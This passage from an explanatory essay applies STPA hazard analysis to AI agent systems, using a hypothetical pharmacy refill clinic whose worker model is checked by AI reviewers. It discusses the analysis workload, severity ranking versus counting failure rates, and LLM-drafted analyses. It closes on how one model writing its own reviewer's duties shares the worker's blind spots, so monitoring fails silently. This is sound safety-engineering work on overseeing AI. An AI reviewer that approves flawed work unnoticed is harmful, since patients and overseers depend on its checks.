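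The score needs some allowance for timing. As the auditors acknowledge, SAE published J3307 only in March 2025, when the project had probably done much of its work. Before then, the team couldn't have prepared the evidence the standard requires. This explains missing paperwork better than missing steps, because the 2018 handbook had already described the main steps.

Both readings are probably partly right. At the NRC, the participants who attended every session met the learning objectives, but Thomas and colleagues found that people also needed practice with an expert to become proficient, beyond reading and presentations. The sessions did not replace the full 80-hour course. A software team that learns STPA from the handbook over a weekend could easily repeat the audited project's mistake and fill a reviewer's prompt with hazards and unsafe control actions without having done the analysis.

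Outsiders may find it difficult to tell whether an STPA was done well. The NRC's staff noted that the quality of an STPA depends on the competence of the people who do it, and that the staff lacked specific enough criteria to judge either the people or the results. A company buying an AI agent is in a weaker position than a nuclear regulator, but it can at least pick a few of the reviewer's duties and ask the seller to trace each one back to an unsafe control action (UCA), a hazard and a loss. If the seller can't, it probably used STPA's terms without doing the analysis.

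### How the work multiplies

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much work the analysis takes. A system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions (UCAs), because each control action can be unsafe in four ways. Each UCA can have four kinds of loss scenario, which makes 320 scenarios. The total grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at 16 scenarios each, although the paper calls this growth potentially exponential. Only the context tables grow exponentially, doubling with each added variable.

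For the refill clinic, the two passes produced 32 UCAs, so the same arithmetic gives 128 scenarios. At 15 minutes each, that is 32 hours of work, not counting analysis of the gate or the pharmacist. A company building a medical product can surely do this much work once, but AI products change every few weeks. A new tool for the worker adds a control action and also creates new contexts in which each reviewer's approval could be unsafe, so part of the old analysis has to be rechecked.

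Leveson and Thomas say that STPA needs less time and fewer resources than traditional methods, but students in the Stuttgart experiment took longer with STPA than with the other two methods. Both may be right, since the students were still learning the method and experts already know it.

At the 2013 meeting, EPRI's project manager, Ray Torok, explained how working from the top down could save effort. An FMEA starts with every component, and analysts spend much of their time on failures that don't affect safety. Torok suggested that if they first worked out which outcomes mattered, a 1,000-page FMEA might shrink to 100 pages. He added "I don't know", so these figures are speculative.

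### Why there are no probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely anything is, because Leveson and Thomas don't regard the mistakes of software and people as random. For example, a reviewer that approves orders with old prescriptions may do so whenever a certain record is missing, and only then.

People who approve systems often need to know how likely a failure is. The NRC defines risk with three questions: what can go wrong, what the consequences are, and how likely it is. Thomas and colleagues argue that STPA identifies what can go wrong and connects it to the consequences. They also say its findings can "inform" the question of likelihood, for example by revealing a design that makes operator mistakes more likely. This is useful, but a regulator comparing two designs still has no numerical estimate of likelihood. HAZCADS keeps fault trees partly for this reason.

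Teams usually rank UCAs by severity instead. This can help them decide which to work on first, but the UCAs often get the same rating. In the STPA of the car system, 16 of the 22 hazards were rated "catastrophic", so most of the list tied for the top rank. The analyst rated a missing collision warning "negligible" because the automatic brakes would still prevent the crash. That breaks Leveson and Thomas's rule against relying on a safeguard, and it puts a real danger at the bottom of the list.

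Ranking unsafe control actions by detectability, as the hospital in Boston did, shows which ones no existing check would catch, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

Multiplying ratings doesn't turn them into probabilities either. Sulaman and colleagues' FMEA multiplies severity, probability and detectability, each rated from 1 to 5. As they describe the scale, a cause gets a 5 for detectability if current controls would almost certainly detect it. A danger that is easy to catch would therefore rank above an equally severe and likely one that nobody would notice. This may only be a mistake in the description, but a reader couldn't tell from the final scores.

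With AI reviewers, some of the missing numbers are unusually easy to get. Nobody can land an aircraft 5,000 times to see how often the crew misses a warning, but a developer can show a reviewer 5,000 test orders in an afternoon. For one UCA, the expected number of dangerous approvals is:

number of orders × share with the dangerous condition × share of those the reviewer misses

Suppose the refill clinic handles 10,000 orders a month, one in 500 is based on an old prescription, and reviewer B misses 10% of these. About two a month will get past reviewer B. A severity ranking would put old prescriptions near the top, but the clinic couldn't use it to work out whether to expect two a month or two in ten years. STPA helps by defining the condition precisely enough for the clinic to count how often it occurs.

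The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. Test orders may be easier than real ones, and the clinic can count old prescriptions only if somebody finds them. For rare disasters, there may be no data on the dangerous condition. It is then reasonable to act because of the severity, without a probability.

### Drafting the analysis with a language model

Language models can fill in hundreds of slots in minutes, which would remove much of the work. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*. They used ChatGPT to analyze an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and compared its UCAs with those in two published human analyses.

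ChatGPT was too unreliable to do the analysis alone. The results improved when people interacted with the model throughout the analysis, and Qi and colleagues concluded that this approach could outperform human experts working alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA produced answers that were more relevant, but also more cautious and less comprehensive.

The human analyses weren't a very demanding comparison. One of the published UCAs for the emergency brake is that braking too long or too short causes a hazard. It specifies no context, so it couldn't become a usable constraint. Today's models are also far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023, so the study is mainly useful for its idea of where a model can help. Qi and colleagues expected models to know about well-known dangers that a particular team has overlooked, but to be less useful for dangers that are new or specific to one system.

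By 2025 the division of labour between engineer and model had become clearer. In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' software, an engineer writes the losses and hazards and draws the control structure. GPT-4o receives these, including an image of the diagram, and drafts up to 50 UCAs or loss scenarios at a time. The engineer dismisses the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report a high degree of accuracy, whereas two earlier studies found that at most about half of a model's outputs were correct.

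The test counts how many of the model's suggestions the engineer accepts, so it doesn't measure completeness. A model that made ten good suggestions but missed the worst danger would get a perfect score. The standard is also lenient, because a suggestion counts as wrong only if it is invented or unrelated to the system or its surroundings. The test case came from the 2018 handbook, which may well have been in GPT-4o's training data.

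Results from 2026 suggest that models now produce plenty of entries, but that it is hard to judge their value. Tetteh and colleagues found that one model listed about four times as many UCAs as another for the same three systems. The essay *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* warns of an "illusion of completeness", in which a long, fluent list looks like a finished analysis.

The essay's remedy is to have the AI model propose scenarios and to check each one against an explicit model of the system. For a smoke alarm, an engineer would ask whether the parts named in a scenario exist, whether the alarm can get into that state, whether one part can affect the other in the way described, and whether the result violates a safety constraint. These checks would remove a lot of nonsense, but they apply only to scenarios the AI has proposed, so they can't reveal any it left out. Checking also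 takes time. If an engineer needs five minutes per scenario, 320 scenarios would take nearly 27 hours, which would use up much of the time saved by using the AI.

### One model in three jobs

A company might go further and have one model write the duties, do the work and review it. Suppose the refill clinic did this, and the model didn't consider that a hospital can stop a drug without the national database showing it. The duties would then omit hospital letters. The worker would take the prescription from the database, and the reviewer would check the order against the same database and approve it. Nothing in the log would look unusual. Test cases based on the duties would also pass, because none would cover hospital letters.

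A blind spot shared by the worker and the reviewer is worse when the same model also writes the reviewer's duties, because the duties then can't correct for it. If somebody else wrote them, one might direct the reviewer to the hospital's letters even though the model wouldn't have thought of looking there.

Asking a person to approve the draft helps less than it seems to, because they can recognise a wrong entry by reading it but have to think of a missing one unprompted. People who accept nearly every permission prompt may also accept nearly every row of a long table. It would probably be better for people to write the losses, hazards and control structure themselves, as the engineers do in Raeisdanaei and colleagues' work, because omissions there affect more of the analysis than later ones. The model can then draft the long tables that follow.

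Using a different model for the duties should also help, especially if two models draft them separately and somebody merges the lists. Dallat and Salmon's result on pooling suggests that merging would find more, although they studied people. The overlap between the lists is a less reliable guide to what is still missing, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may miss the same things. Two nearly identical lists could both be complete or both have the same gap.

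The company can find out more by copying EPRI's blind test. It can leave a few of its own past incidents out of the system's description, have the model draft the analysis, and check whether the incidents' causes appear in the draft. The incidents should be unpublished, because the model may have read about published ones in training.
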